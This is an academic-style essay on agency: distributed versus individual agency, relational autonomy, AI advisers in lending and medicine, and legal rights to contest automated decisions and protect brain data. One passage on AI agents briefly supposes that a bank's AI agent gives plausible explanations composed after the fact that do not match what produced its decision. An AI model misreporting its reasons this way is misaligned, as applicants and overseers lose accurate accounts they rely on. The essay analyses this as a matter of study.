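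In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) describe being charged with bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, the idea that technology dictates what society does. They answer that their critics assume events must be explained either by nature or by society. They reject this choice because they think researchers have to explain how people came to draw the line between the two. They consider their own programme the only way out of the difficulty.

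Their answer gives a reason for describing scallops and biologists in the same terms, but it doesn't explain how we could learn what scallops do except through people. Collins and Yearley are right about that, and their warning applies equally to a bank that tells an applicant the system declined her. But their objection concerns how we know what the larvae did, and to deny that the larvae were agents we need a reason that concerns the larvae themselves. Even if we learn only from people that the larvae failed to attach themselves, the larvae's behaviour may still have wrecked the project.

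### Asking why and giving advice

One reason to count only persons as agents in the full sense is that nobody can ask a creature such as a larva why it did something. *Moral agency without responsibility*, by Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, argues that writers on technology should reserve the word "agent" for humans, starting from the way people explain events. If a woman opens a window, we can explain it by her aim of airing the room, but if the wind blows it open, we can only describe what caused it.

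Fritz and colleagues also describe how a single action can have several levels. A man bends his finger, which pulls a trigger, which fires a bullet, which kills someone. Asking "why?" takes us up from the finger to the killing, and asking "how?" takes us back down. A person can mislead others by describing only the lowest level, as the man would if he said he had only bent his finger. The clerk would do much the same if she told the applicant she had only signed a letter. Examining a scoring model may show which inputs raised or lowered the score, but this answers "how?". To learn why low scores lead to refusals, we have to ask the bank.

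Some philosophers reply that we could in principle restate any explanation that cites intentions as one that cites only physical causes, in which case the woman and the wind differ less than we think. But a complete account of what happened in the woman's brain would not show that she lacked a reason for opening the window, or that the wind had one.

Organisations are harder for this view to rule out than scallops or door closers, because they can also answer "why?". A bank can explain that it refuses low scorers to avoid bad loans, and it may have reached that policy through a procedure that no employee controlled. Some philosophers therefore count companies and states as agents in their own right. Defenders of the individual can insist that a person always does the explaining, but that person may be giving the bank's reasons rather than her own.

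Luciano Floridi, whose work Fritz and colleagues criticise, leaves intentions out of his definition of an agent. He counts a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, operates on its own and adapts. A program that ranks job applicants could then be a moral agent because its rankings can discriminate against women. Floridi does not think the program would be morally responsible, but he calls it accountable, meaning that people could modify or delete it. Fritz and colleagues prefer to say that the program has moral effects and that only people are moral agents. Both sides can describe the same discrimination, and they agree that the program is not responsible for it. They disagree mainly about whether calling the program an agent helps people see who is responsible.

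The last argument is based on the advice that theorists of distributed agency give. Krieger wants designers of socio-technical systems to admit openly that they don't start from the individual. He is addressing people who can consider his reasons, change their plans and be held responsible for ignoring him. People don't give such advice to thresholds or speed bumps. According to this argument, if designers can take advice, at least some individuals are agents in the full sense.

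Krieger could reply that he is addressing firms and professions, or that his advice is itself one more influence on a network that includes designers. The first reply raises the same problem, because a firm takes advice when people in it discuss the advice and act on it. The second is consistent, but it describes his advice as an observer would. A designer deciding whether to follow it has to make up her mind and can't just wait to see what the network does. This is Korsgaard's practical point again, and it shows that people cannot avoid treating themselves as agents when they deliberate, though a sceptic could still call that an unavoidable illusion.

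### From dependence to myth

Krieger argues that individual agency is a myth because people depend on help, but this follows only if individual agency means acting without any help. Kant and Bratman do not assume this, and neither do most defenders of the individual. Kant asks whether a person adopted the principle she acts on, and Bratman thinks plans are so useful to us partly because our time and knowledge are limited.

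Bratman explains even acting together in terms of what each individual intends. On his account, each of the two pilots preparing to land an MD-80 intends that they land the plane together, and that they do so partly because the other intends it too. Each responds to what the other does and wants their detailed plans to fit together. They believe that each one's intention depends on the other's continuing, and that they will succeed if both continue. All of this is common knowledge between them. When these attitudes lead to the landing in the right way, the pilots have acted together, and Bratman can explain this without referring to any mind except theirs. Because this kind of partnership consists of individual agency, it can't be evidence against individual agency.

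The account fits the cockpit better than the refused loan. The scoring company, the managers and the clerk may never have intended anything together, and some of them may not know that the others exist. Bratman describes what he calls basic cases of shared intention, so he doesn't claim to cover every process that involves many people. For the loan, someone who holds that only persons are full agents has to trace several separate actions that together produced the refusal.

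The premise that depending on something else disqualifies an agent would also rule out distributed agency. Suppose that a soldier watches a radar screen for missiles, and that agency belongs to the soldier and the radar together because neither could detect a missile alone. The pair depends on a commander who can order a response, so by the same reasoning agency belongs to the whole unit. The unit depends on the rest of the army, and the army on its allies, so no arrangement small enough to be of interest would count as an agent. Anyone who wants to say that the soldier and the radar act together has to allow that an agent can depend on things outside itself, and in that case an individual can be an agent despite such dependence.

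It is easier to defend the more modest premise that some kinds of dependence remove or limit a person's agency. Bratman discusses Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. The rope served his plan, and he managed his own conduct well. But Bratman denies that Ulysses was governing himself while they sang, because the rope had blocked his choice. Pilots who rely on the speed markers in the cockpit can still respond if something looks wrong, but a clerk can't if the software won't release money for a low-scoring applicant. Both depend on technology, so we learn little about a person's agency from that fact unless we also know which kind of dependence it is.

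### AI agents that give reasons

Defenders of the capacity view used to have an easy answer to comparisons between people and machines, because machines did not do what the view requires of an agent. AI agents now make plans, work through long tasks with little supervision, change their approach when a step fails, and explain their choices when asked. Fritz and colleagues wrote about programs that ranked job applicants or scored defendants, which could not discuss what they had done. Their distinction between "why?" and "how?" no longer separates people from machines as clearly.

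Suppose the bank replaces its clerk with an AI agent. The system reads the woman's application, asks her for a missing payslip, and then refuses the loan. When she asks why, it replies that the repayments would take too much of her income. She points out that it has counted a debt she paid off in the spring, so it checks her records and approves the loan. The AI agent gave her a better answer than the clerk could have, and she could change the outcome by arguing.

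The explanation may not match what produced the refusal, because an AI agent could compose a plausible reason afterwards. The bank can partly test this by changing the woman's income or debts in the file and seeing whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. A bad result would show that the AI agent's explanations are unreliable, which matters a good deal to applicants. But it wouldn't settle whether the AI agent is an agent in the full sense, because people also invent explanations for what they have done, and we still consider them agents.

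Defenders can say that the AI agent still lacks commitment. Bratman's planners stick to a plan unless they have a reason to give it up, and their plans are part of their own standpoint. The bank wrote the AI agent's goals and could replace them overnight. This argument is incomplete, because employers also set clerks' goals, and nobody chooses the upbringing that first gave them their values. A defender would have to explain why goals that come from training and instructions can't become the AI agent's own. Bratman's followers also can't object that there is nobody inside the machine, since he explains human self-governance without a little person inside the head. If plans are whatever settles questions, rules out options and guides later steps, an AI agent seems to have at least some plans.

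The AI agent may also lack a stake in the outcome. If it is wrong, the woman may lose a home, while the AI agent loses nothing. This is an important moral difference, but the capacity view as stated does not mention stakes. A defender who adds them has to explain why acting for reasons requires having something to lose. Korsgaard's work suggests one explanation. People have to resolve their conflicting motives because each has a single body and a single life to lead. A bank could run a thousand copies of the same AI agent, and if one approved an application that another refused, neither would have to reconcile the two decisions. That is some reason to deny that the copies have Korsgaard's kind of unity, though it would be a weaker reason for a robot with one body and a long memory.

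The AI agent may also lack the standing to be blamed. A clerk who accepts blame can feel guilty, apologise and try to make amends, whereas a company that retrains or deletes an AI agent is doing something closer to repair. But this argument can easily become circular. If blaming the AI agent makes no sense because it is not an agent, that can't also be the proof that it is not one. To avoid the circle, a defender of the view has to name an ability that blame requires, such as feeling guilt, and show that AI agents lack it. The case for restricting full agency to persons was much easier to make when planning and giving reasons were enough to set persons apart.

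### The person that oversight rules assume

The capacity view also lies behind many demands that a human supervise automated systems. European and United Nations guidelines on AI call for human oversight without defining a human agent in any detail. Academics and campaigners who make the same demand are more explicit. They want a person present because people can reason, understand a situation and judge what is valuable. Advocates of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, for example, want everything a weapon does to be traceable to at least one person who designed or operated it.

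Critics object that this picture describes people at their best. An operator who can judge a target carefully can also get tired, frightened or distracted, and a rule that puts her beside the machine does not ensure that she will judge carefully. Working with the machine may also erode the skills she was put there to use. And if she and the machine together reach a judgment that neither would have reached alone, there may be no human judgment to trace it back to.

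Some of these critics would define an agent by its impact instead. Suppose two doctors examine the same patient with the same ultrasound machine. The first ignores the images and the second relies on them. On this definition, the machine is an agent only in the second case, and it may have more agency than the second doctor if she simply follows the images. The definition also applies to people, so a technician whose firm ignores her warnings has less agency than she would in a firm that listened.

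The definition draws attention to whether a person's judgment changes anything, which oversight rules can miss. But we can already describe that as a question of control. The ignored technician has formed a view for good reasons and could defend it. It seems more accurate to say that her firm has left her without influence than that it has made her less of an agent, and the first description makes it easier to explain what the firm did wrong. A definition based on impact would also count dice as agents whenever someone rolls them to make a decision.

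The critics' evidence about tired and deskilled operators counts against any rule that merely requires a human to be present, but not against the capacity view itself, whose defenders can accept that people need time, information and authority to use their judgment. Even some who would define agency by impact grant that the older capacity view explains human rights better. A slave and a feudal lord can both act for reasons, even if the slave's choices are allowed to affect very little, and on the capacity view that ability is enough to give them the same claim to protection.

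## Views that keep individual agency but make it depend on others

On the capacity view, a slave is as much an agent as a feudal lord, though the slave can seldom carry out what he decides. Some philosophers think an account of agency or autonomy should explain this difference as well as what the two have in common. Most of them still think individuals are the ones who act, but they hold that how far a person can govern her own life or achieve her aims depends partly on how others treat her.

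### Relations as a cause and as a part

Many feminist philosophers at first distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to mean being a "self-made man" who needs nobody. Later writers wanted to recover the idea because what oppression does to people is hard to explain without it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected some of this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, divides relational accounts into causal and constitutive ones.

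On a causal account, relationships help or hinder people in developing the abilities that make them autonomous. A child whose parents and friends take her wishes seriously may learn to examine them herself, while a girl whose family values only marriage may never consider a career. A follower of Kant or Bratman could accept all of this. Baumann (2008) explains in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* that, on a constitutive account, a person's autonomy consists at least partly in her social environment or standing.

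Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, illustrates the difference between causal and constitutive accounts with an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana. Two women have come to endorse life as submissive housewives through the same psychological process. One could leave that life, but the other's society gives her no way to. On a causal account, the women are equally autonomous as long as their minds are alike. On a constitutive account such as Oshana's, the woman who could leave is more autonomous, even if she never thinks of leaving. Oshana holds that autonomy requires real power over the important matters in one's life, so she also counts a competent prisoner as autonomous once he is free, even if he would rather return to prison.

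Oshana in effect treats control over one's life as part of autonomy. Khader objects that this view could harm the people it is meant to help. If autonomy entitles people to make their own decisions, and oppressed people have less of it by definition, then the powerful gain a reason to decide for them. Khader also asks what we gain by calling opportunities "autonomy" when we already have a word for them. As with the technician whose firm ignores her, we can say the second housewife lacks power without denying that her values are her own.

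### Would she reject the desire if she knew?

If autonomy depended only on a person's present state of mind, she would appear to govern herself even if a hypnotist had implanted both a desire and her wholehearted endorsement of it. The philosopher John Christman therefore considers how the desire arose. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentically a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. In his 2009 version, a desire is not authentically hers if critical reflection on its history would lead her to judge it negatively or feel negatively about it, which Christman calls being alienated from it. He also requires that she be competent to reflect.

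Suppose a man learns that he supports a political party mainly because his father did. His loyalty passes the test unless the discovery dismays him. The test allows people to want anything, including a life of obedience, so the women in the piety movement Mahmood studied could pass it. This is an advantage, because people can govern themselves and still choose badly.

But a process that shapes a person's desires may also shape the standards she would use to judge it. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". He uses her case as an objection to Christman's earlier version, because she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. The later version has much the same problem, since if she learned where her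 ideas about beauty came from, she might judge their origin by those same ideas and find nothing wrong.

Andrea Westlund argues that autonomy depends instead on whether a person holds herself answerable for her commitments. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Benson's student could pass this test too, because people who have embraced oppressive norms are often confident in defending them.

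### Deeds that need other people

A person whose desires are fully her own may still be unable to act on them effectively. Krause (2017) argues in *Agency* that agency involves having an effect as well as making a choice, and criticises work on relational autonomy for still tying agency to intentional choice. She draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that one person begins an action and others help to complete it. When Krause steps up to the lectern on the first day of a course, her students recognise what she is doing and respond. Without that response, which she calls uptake, she could not begin the course. She can switch on a light without uptake, but much of what people do in social and political life requires it.

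Krause calls agency "non-sovereign" because people can be agents without controlling the results of what they do. Objects also affect what people can do. The stairs to a campus library help her reach the door but stop someone in a wheelchair. She does not count the stairs as an agent, because an agent must be able to respond to norms, meaning ideas about what ought to be, which a mere cause can't do. Nobody holds Hurricane Katrina to account, for example, for the misery it caused in New Orleans. Krause allows that some animals may respond to norms. AI agents that give reasons are as hard to place on her account as on the capacity view.

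Krause's clearest case of prejudice comes from her time as a student, when she raised funds door to door. One night in a rich white suburb of Boston, a young Black colleague she calls David strolled up to the car late. When the manager told him he could at least have run, David answered that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television, and the manager would be collecting him from the police station. David was able to run and knew what he wanted to do, but he could not simply hurry to a car, because the neighbours would have treated his running as a sign of guilt. Krause finds the same pattern in James Baldwin's account of finding himself "doing" things he had never intended because of how people reacted to the colour of his skin.

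A defender of the capacity view would say that prejudice restricted what David could achieve but did not diminish his agency. Krause disagrees because she counts effectiveness as part of agency. That is partly a choice of definition, but her account also requires a view about justice before we can tell whether someone's agency has failed. She says that Oedipus remained the agent of killing his father, although he did not know who the man was, while Baldwin's agency failed. In both cases the effects differed from what was intended. Krause distinguishes Baldwin's case on the ground that unjust inequality prevented others from seeing who he was and what he was trying to do. The woman who was refused a loan also needed uptake, from the bank, but its refusal alone does not show that her agency failed in the way Baldwin's did.

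### Decisions made by alliances

In *Accidental Agents*, Crowley (2022) leaves less agency to the individual than Krause does. He wants to keep the ideas of decision, commitment and responsibility but apply them to groups of people and things. He answers critics such as Andreas Malm, who says only beings with minds can resist climate change. Crowley replies that several theorists of distributed agency do distinguish human action from other kinds and mainly want people to act more wisely. But he concedes that Latour's account leaves too little room for political conflict.

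Crowley distinguishes an array, which is whatever is present in a situation, from an alliance, which is the part of the array that comes to act together. Suppose forty people in a town have been refused loans. They, their letters and the local newspaper form an array. One of them enters the scores in a spreadsheet, which reveals a pattern by postcode. The newspaper prints it, and the applicants demand that the bank stop using the scores. They have now formed an alliance, which can be decisive in both of Crowley's senses because it makes a major difference and takes one side of a conflict with a commitment to what should happen next. The whole alliance is responsible, but its members have different kinds and amounts of responsibility depending on their positions in it.

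Theorists of distributed agency can use this to answer the charge that they must treat every contributor alike or avoid taking sides. But the alliance may not be able to decide anything without relying on abilities that only some of its members have. If the bank offers the applicants money to drop the campaign, the applicants, unlike the spreadsheet, can discuss whether accepting would be fair. Crowley refuses to say in advance which kinds of beings have such abilities. Krause's distinction between agents and causes explains more simply why the bank would make its offer to the people.

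### AI in professional decisions and in education

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply some of these ideas to professionals who make decisions with AI. They divide autonomy within a particular area of skill, such as diagnosis, into competence and authenticity. To be autonomous in diagnosis, a doctor must make informed judgments (competence) and be guided by values that are her own (authenticity).

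Competence suffers if users can't tell when a system is failing. A person can see that a shovel is broken, and a radiologist knows that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes at the wrong time. AI systems often give no comparable warning, so users don't know when to check their output. Over time, users may also lose skills or confidence and become less able to catch mistakes.

Authenticity suffers if a system changes people's values without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a person must at least be able to become aware of a change in her values, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. Their proposal builds on historical accounts like Christman's but requires that she actually have access to the change.

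Their most revealing example, NarxCare, doesn't fit neatly into either part. NarxCare is a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences or face prosecution. Such a doctor may have sound judgment and settled values and still be unable to disagree safely. Oshana's account describes her position better, because she lacks practical power. She also resembles David, since others may take good care as evidence of wrongdoing.

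Buijsman and colleagues recommend changing how people and AI systems work together. A system could warn a doctor when a case differs greatly from its training data, or point out that some of a patient's painkillers were for a pet. People could also do separate tasks instead of correcting the system's work. In one breast cancer study, a radiologist and an AI system examined scans independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. This was more efficient than the usual two radiologists and detected cancer better. The radiologist also kept practising the whole task. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for warnings is weaker.

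*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers discussed four ways to safeguard agency. People can oversee AI systems, divide work with them so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses, and learn when to trust or challenge them. The fourth approach treats agency as emerging from relations among people, technologies and institutions, and moves the focus from individual autonomy to distributed agency. For example, parents may lose some agency if an AI system takes over homework help, while teachers may gain some if the system writes routine feedback and they spend the time helping students use that feedback.

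Viberg and colleagues also want AI systems to remain subordinate to human intentions. The claim that agency arises from a network is compatible with this aim but does not support it, because a network could also work smoothly with people following the software. Putting human intentions first needs a separate reason, and Viberg and colleagues offer one when they describe education as a humanistic pursuit that fosters empathy and tolerance.

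### Which dependence is harmful?

The main objection to all these views is that they show people depend on others but don't distinguish harmful dependence from other kinds. A student depends on her teacher, and a frightened wife depends on her husband. If both are examples of relational agency, the term gives no reason to protect one relationship and end the other.

The theorists offer criteria for when dependence undermines agency, but these come from their views about reflection, power or justice, not from dependence itself. Christman would ask whether the person would reject what the relationship has made her want, Westlund whether she can still answer for it, and Oshana whether she has the power to live differently. For Krause, unjust inequality turns ordinary dependence into a failure of agency.

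Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably lose some of her ability to code alone if she produces better code with an AI assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, is more precise. It counts a loss of skill as disempowering only if the skill is integral to perceiving things accurately, forming authentic value judgments or acting on one's values. By that criterion, someone who opposes clearing a forest could safely forget how to format a letter to the council, but not how to work out why the forest matters to her. The criterion is useful but can be hard to apply, because writing the letter may be how she works out what she thinks.

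### Two people with the same advice

Petra and Irene are both about to retire, with the same savings, health and values. Each consults an AI adviser, which recommends exchanging her savings for a fixed income for life. Petra asks what would happen if she died early, learns that the payments would stop, and accepts the recommendation anyway. Irene's version of the adviser doesn't take questions, and she accepts too. Either woman could refuse without penalty, so both have control over the decision. The recommendation happens to suit them equally well.

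Christman's test probably does not distinguish Petra from Irene. To apply it, we imagine Irene reflecting on how she came to want the fixed income, with the information she actually lacks. Since she shares Petra's values, she would probably be as content with it as Petra is. She would fail the test only if she resented having been unable to ask. But Petra could have discovered a bad recommendation and refused it, whereas Irene was lucky that hers was good.

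Westlund's test does not distinguish between them either, if both are willing to answer for their choice. When Irene's sister asks why she gave up her savings, Irene may take the question seriously even though she has little to say in reply. They are also equal on Oshana's account, because both could refuse. That would change if Irene's pension scheme imposed a heavy penalty for ignoring the adviser, much as NarxCare puts doctors at risk.

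On Krause's account, the two cases do differ. Petra gets an answer, and her question becomes part of how she decides, while Irene questions the adviser and gets no answer. Whether this is a failure of agency like Baldwin's depends on why Irene got the version without answers. The case for calling it one would be stronger if the provider gave that version to people it assumed could not understand an explanation. Crowley could say that the women have different positions in different alliances, and place more of the responsibility for Irene's decision on the provider.

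Petra and Irene differ most clearly on the competence condition that Buijsman and colleagues use. If the adviser had wrongly assumed that both women were in perfect health, Petra could have found the mistake, but Irene could not. Irene is therefore less able to tell whether the decision serves her own aims, even though it does. The two women do not differ on the authenticity condition, which Buijsman and colleagues also use, unless the adviser has changed what one of them values without her noticing.

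The results change if both women have Petra's version of the adviser but Irene has stopped asking questions. Krause's account no longer distinguishes the two women, because the adviser would respond to Irene if she asked. Westlund's account now distinguishes them if Irene treats the adviser's word as final and won't consider her sister's objection. Christman's account still may not, since Irene might learn how she came to trust the adviser and be happy about it. If Irene has lost the ability to judge whether advice fits her life, she also meets the criterion for harmful deskilling in *Who's in Charge?*.

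A provider could solve Irene's original problem by letting her ask questions, but that would not help once she had stopped asking them. For cases like this, Buijsman and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as a pause that prompts the user to reflect. The adviser might ask Irene what she wants from retirement before recommending anything. Buijsman and colleagues think such measures are promising but say researchers still need to test how well they work.

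## The case for protecting individual agency by law

The company behind Irene's AI adviser may have little reason to let her ask questions or to make her pause if customers like her bring in just as much money without these features. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to protect individual agency whether or not companies gain from it. They argue that people need a way to challenge decisions about their lives and that those who run automated systems can take it away, though they don't claim that people decide alone.

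### Who gets to be a party

Legislators can give individuals the power to challenge decisions without taking a view on whether anyone ever acts without the help of technology. They already decide whom the law treats as a party, usually for practical reasons. A company can sue, own land and go bankrupt because legislation allows it, and courts don't first have to determine whether companies have minds. In many countries, a young woman who signs a contract on her eighteenth birthday is bound by it, but she could have escaped it if she had signed the day before, when she reasoned just as well.

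The Brussels legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt explains in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019) that such legal facts come about through statements that do what they describe. When a registrar declares two people married, they are married. Contracts and property work similarly, and people plan their lives around them. An applicant's right to challenge a refusal would be as real as a marriage, even if nobody could discover it by studying her brain or phone. Hildebrandt writes that "being human is being technological", and does not think of people as independent of their tools.

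To challenge a decision, a person needs a reason that the law recognises. Hildebrandt therefore separates justifying a decision from explaining it. A judge's breakfast or politics might explain a ruling, but the court can't cite them to justify it. A bank could explain exactly how its model led it to refuse a woman a loan and still have discriminated against her unlawfully. The refusal could also be lawful even if the model relied on something as trivial as the time of day she applied, because lenders are largely free to choose their customers. An explanation may therefore not help her much without a rule that the bank may have broken and somebody with the authority to enforce it.

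Some explanations do give people something to act on. Hildebrandt supports a proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to be different for her to get the result she wanted. The bank might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer credit card, without revealing how its model works. Hildebrandt adds that the bank might have to change too. If having a second card does little to predict whether people repay, the bank should change its model.

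### Decisions that nobody sees

OQ at least knew that a lender had refused her. If a bank used the same scores to choose who sees its advertisements for cheap loans, a woman with a low score would never see the offer or receive a refusal she could challenge. Hildebrandt takes up Dan McQuillan's observation that data science works by "converting predictions to pre-emptions". Because the bank predicted that the woman wouldn't repay, it would never offer her the loan, and its records couldn't show whether the prediction was right.

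Hildebrandt had worked on this problem earlier with the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy. Their collection *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* (2011) takes its title from IBM's plan for computer systems that would manage themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. If a system adjusts a person's surroundings to what it predicts she will want, she may seldom have to say what she wants. A court has to let the parties speak, but Rouvroy was concerned that such systems deal with data profiles and likely behaviour, and so give people few occasions to account for themselves.

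This worry would remain even if predictions became more accurate. Hildebrandt argues that manipulation depends on how organisations rearrange people's surroundings in response to predictions they believe, whether or not those predictions are correct. She quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that the trouble with theories of behaviourism is that they could become true. Someone who sees only the offers that fit her profile may come to behave as predicted, and it will then look as if the prediction had revealed something about her.

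### The incomputable self

Hildebrandt calls the self "incomputable", drawing on the sociologist George Herbert Mead's distinction between "I" and "me". The "me" is a person as she appears in descriptions, including her own, and the "I" is the one describing. When a person tries to describe her "I", she produces another "me", but Hildebrandt does not mean that people have a hidden core that no computer can reach. Data about a person are also descriptions from outside, and analysts can compute many different ones from the same life. Hildebrandt thinks that finding a way among these possible identities helps sustain a person's agency, and that a system diminishes that agency by fixing on one of them.

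Her account of machine learning illustrates this. In a standard definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, a program learns if its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience. A checkers program's task is to play checkers, its measure is the percentage of games it wins, and its experience is practice against itself. The choices are harder in credit scoring, and the same woman could get a different score depending on what the company chooses. The company could try to predict missed payments over one year or over the whole loan. It could treat an unpaid debt as worse than a wrongly refused customer, or as equally bad. It might train the model only on people who received loans, since it can't know how the others would have behaved.

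Hildebrandt wants the people a system will affect to be able to dispute design choices while the designers are still making them. She calls this agonistic machine learning, after a theory of democracy that values continuing disagreement. Designers would have to say what they were trying to predict, and to report how well the system did on several measures, since a single flattering measure could hide its weaknesses.

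This proposal is easier to defend than the philosophy behind it. Even if a complete description of a person is possible in principle, no scoring company has produced one. The claim that a person cannot be fully computed also does not by itself separate machines from officials, because a clerk who glances at a file reduces an applicant to a few facts too. The better reason for a legal right is that somebody chose how to describe the applicant, and she has to live with the results.

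### Protection for people who are not self-sufficient

The organisations that make these choices usually know far more than the people affected. SCHUFA knew how much each factor counted in OQ's score, but she did not. A bank can also compare thousands of applicants, while each applicant sees only her own case. Hildebrandt draws on the computer scientist Philip Agre to describe another imbalance. Computers can process only what people do in a recordable form, so organisations redesign activities to produce the records they need. A customer filling in a bank's form must describe her life in the bank's categories, and may have nowhere to mention that she missed a payment because she was in hospital.

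Defenders of legal protection conclude that it should belong to the individual. The bank can change its scoring company, and the scoring company can replace its model, but the applicant still faces the consequences when she goes to another lender. If the right to challenge a refusal belonged to the bank, model and customer together, the bank would in practice decide when to use it.

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, defends protection of this kind in *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012), but she rejects the idea that individuals are self-sufficient. She thinks that culture, other people and technology shape everyone from the start, but that people still have some room to adapt what they are given, for example by trying out a new interest or using a tool in a way its maker did not foresee. For Cohen, privacy protects this room and is the ongoing work of managing the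 boundary between oneself and others. The *Introduction* (2019) to a journal issue on privacy theory names Irwin Altman, who wrote about privacy in the 1970s, as a predecessor of this idea.

Cohen also wants the law to preserve gaps between systems, which she calls semantic discontinuity. If records of a man's visits to a website about gambling addiction never reach his bank, he can look for help without worrying about his mortgage. Combining those records with the bank's might make his credit score more accurate, but it would give him a reason to avoid the website.

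Cohen argues that people's dependence on technology is a reason to protect them. People's surroundings shape them, so it matters a great deal who controls those surroundings and within what limits. A self-sufficient person, who could form her values in almost any surroundings, would have little to fear from that control. Clark and Chalmers reached a similar conclusion about anyone who tampers with Otto's notebook, but Cohen's argument doesn't depend on their claim that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

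### Rights over mental life

Technologies that read or alter brain activity have led some scientists and lawyers to propose stronger rights. Huxiu's 2026 article *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (roughly, "Tech giants want to harvest your brain") describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste at Columbia University. His team trained mice to drink when stripes on a screen moved up and down, and to stop when they moved from side to side. The researchers recorded which neurons fired, then turned off the screen and activated the same neurons with a laser. The mice drank, or stopped drinking, as if they had seen the stripes.

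Yuste expects that researchers will eventually be able to do the same to humans. Consumer headsets can't do anything like this, since they pick up faint electrical signals through the skull, but their makers already collect data that users may not realise they are giving away. Huxiu reports that the Neurorights Foundation, with which Yuste works, examined 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data. Two thirds could share the data with others.

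Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for a right to cognitive liberty, or self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. It would protect people who want to use neurotechnology as well as those who refuse it. She would secure it largely by interpreting existing human rights more broadly, extending privacy to include mental privacy and freedom of thought to cover more than religion and belief. Yuste and his colleagues have proposed specific "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy, personal identity and protection from algorithmic bias.

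Chile went furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. He used it without a paid licence, so the recordings of his brain activity went to the company's cloud and he could not export them. He sued, and in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

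The ruling is a good example of what a right to contest can do. Girardi did not have to prove that Emotiv had changed his mind about anything or that he had been a self-sufficient individual beforehand. But he had helped create the rule he relied on, and few headset buyers know as much about their rights.

Other governments and international bodies have been less willing to create new rights. In 2021, a round table organised by the Council of Europe with the OECD concluded that neurorights might become important but that it could be premature to develop them. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, a study of European regulation, reports that the debate appears to be ending and that even the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website.

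Support for particular protections has nonetheless continued. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that in August 2026 António Guterres asked states to prohibit compulsory brain-based lie detection and similar methods in the justice system. His recommendations don't bind governments, but they suggest that the argument has been more about whether protection needs a new name than about whether police should be able to use these methods on suspects.

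### What individual rights leave out

A right over one's own brain data may be too narrow even if everyone can exercise that right. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addresses this in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), a statement on systems that combine AI with neurotechnology to monitor, interpret or influence mental activity. The group draws attention to what it calls infrastructures, including the devices, models and cloud services and the business practices that connect them. It considers these "a different governance challenge" from protecting individuals' data, because they embody political, economic and moral choices.

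Some companies already sell headbands that monitor workers' attention. Suppose a warehouse worker wears one for a month and then uses her right to have her recordings deleted. This doesn't change the model that judged her attention, which was trained on other people's brain recordings and will work just as well on her replacement. Nor does it change her employer's policy on how much inattention is too much. A rule about what employers may do with such a system would protect both workers. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) also favours rules about use, though mainly because they would leave basic researchers free to work.

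The European Group on Ethics would keep individual rights. According to *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), a summary of the group's statement, it recommends stronger protection for brain data and for the inferences companies draw from them. It also wants to protect individuals against disproportionate control when others use such data to make important decisions. It asks for public bodies able to govern the infrastructures and for a review of existing European rules. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed, so part of its case depends on developments that may come later.

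### Does the law enshrine a myth?

Krieger charges that humanism has written a myth, that of the self-sufficient individual, into law. The charge fails against a right to contest, because a legislator can grant that right without claiming that anyone acts alone. It is stronger against laws that rely on consent. If a court treats every click on "I agree" as the free choice of an independent person, the myth harms users, because a company can shift responsibility onto them when they had no real alternative and did not read the terms.

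Cohen and Hildebrandt can accept this criticism, since neither believes in such an individual. The criticism gives legislators a reason to put less weight on consent and more on what companies may do and what people can contest afterwards. Teo (2025) argues that AI is challenging the core conceptions behind human rights law. If she is correct, rights should last better when they depend on a modest claim about who bears the consequences than on a grand one about human independence.

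### Would people get worse decisions?

Many governments have endorsed a right to have a human review important automated decisions. *The right to human decision*, a paper on these proposals, lists the European Union, China, the United States and the African Union among the supporters. But a human may make a worse decision than the machine. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a general justification for such a right, focusing on decisions by the state, but finds none.

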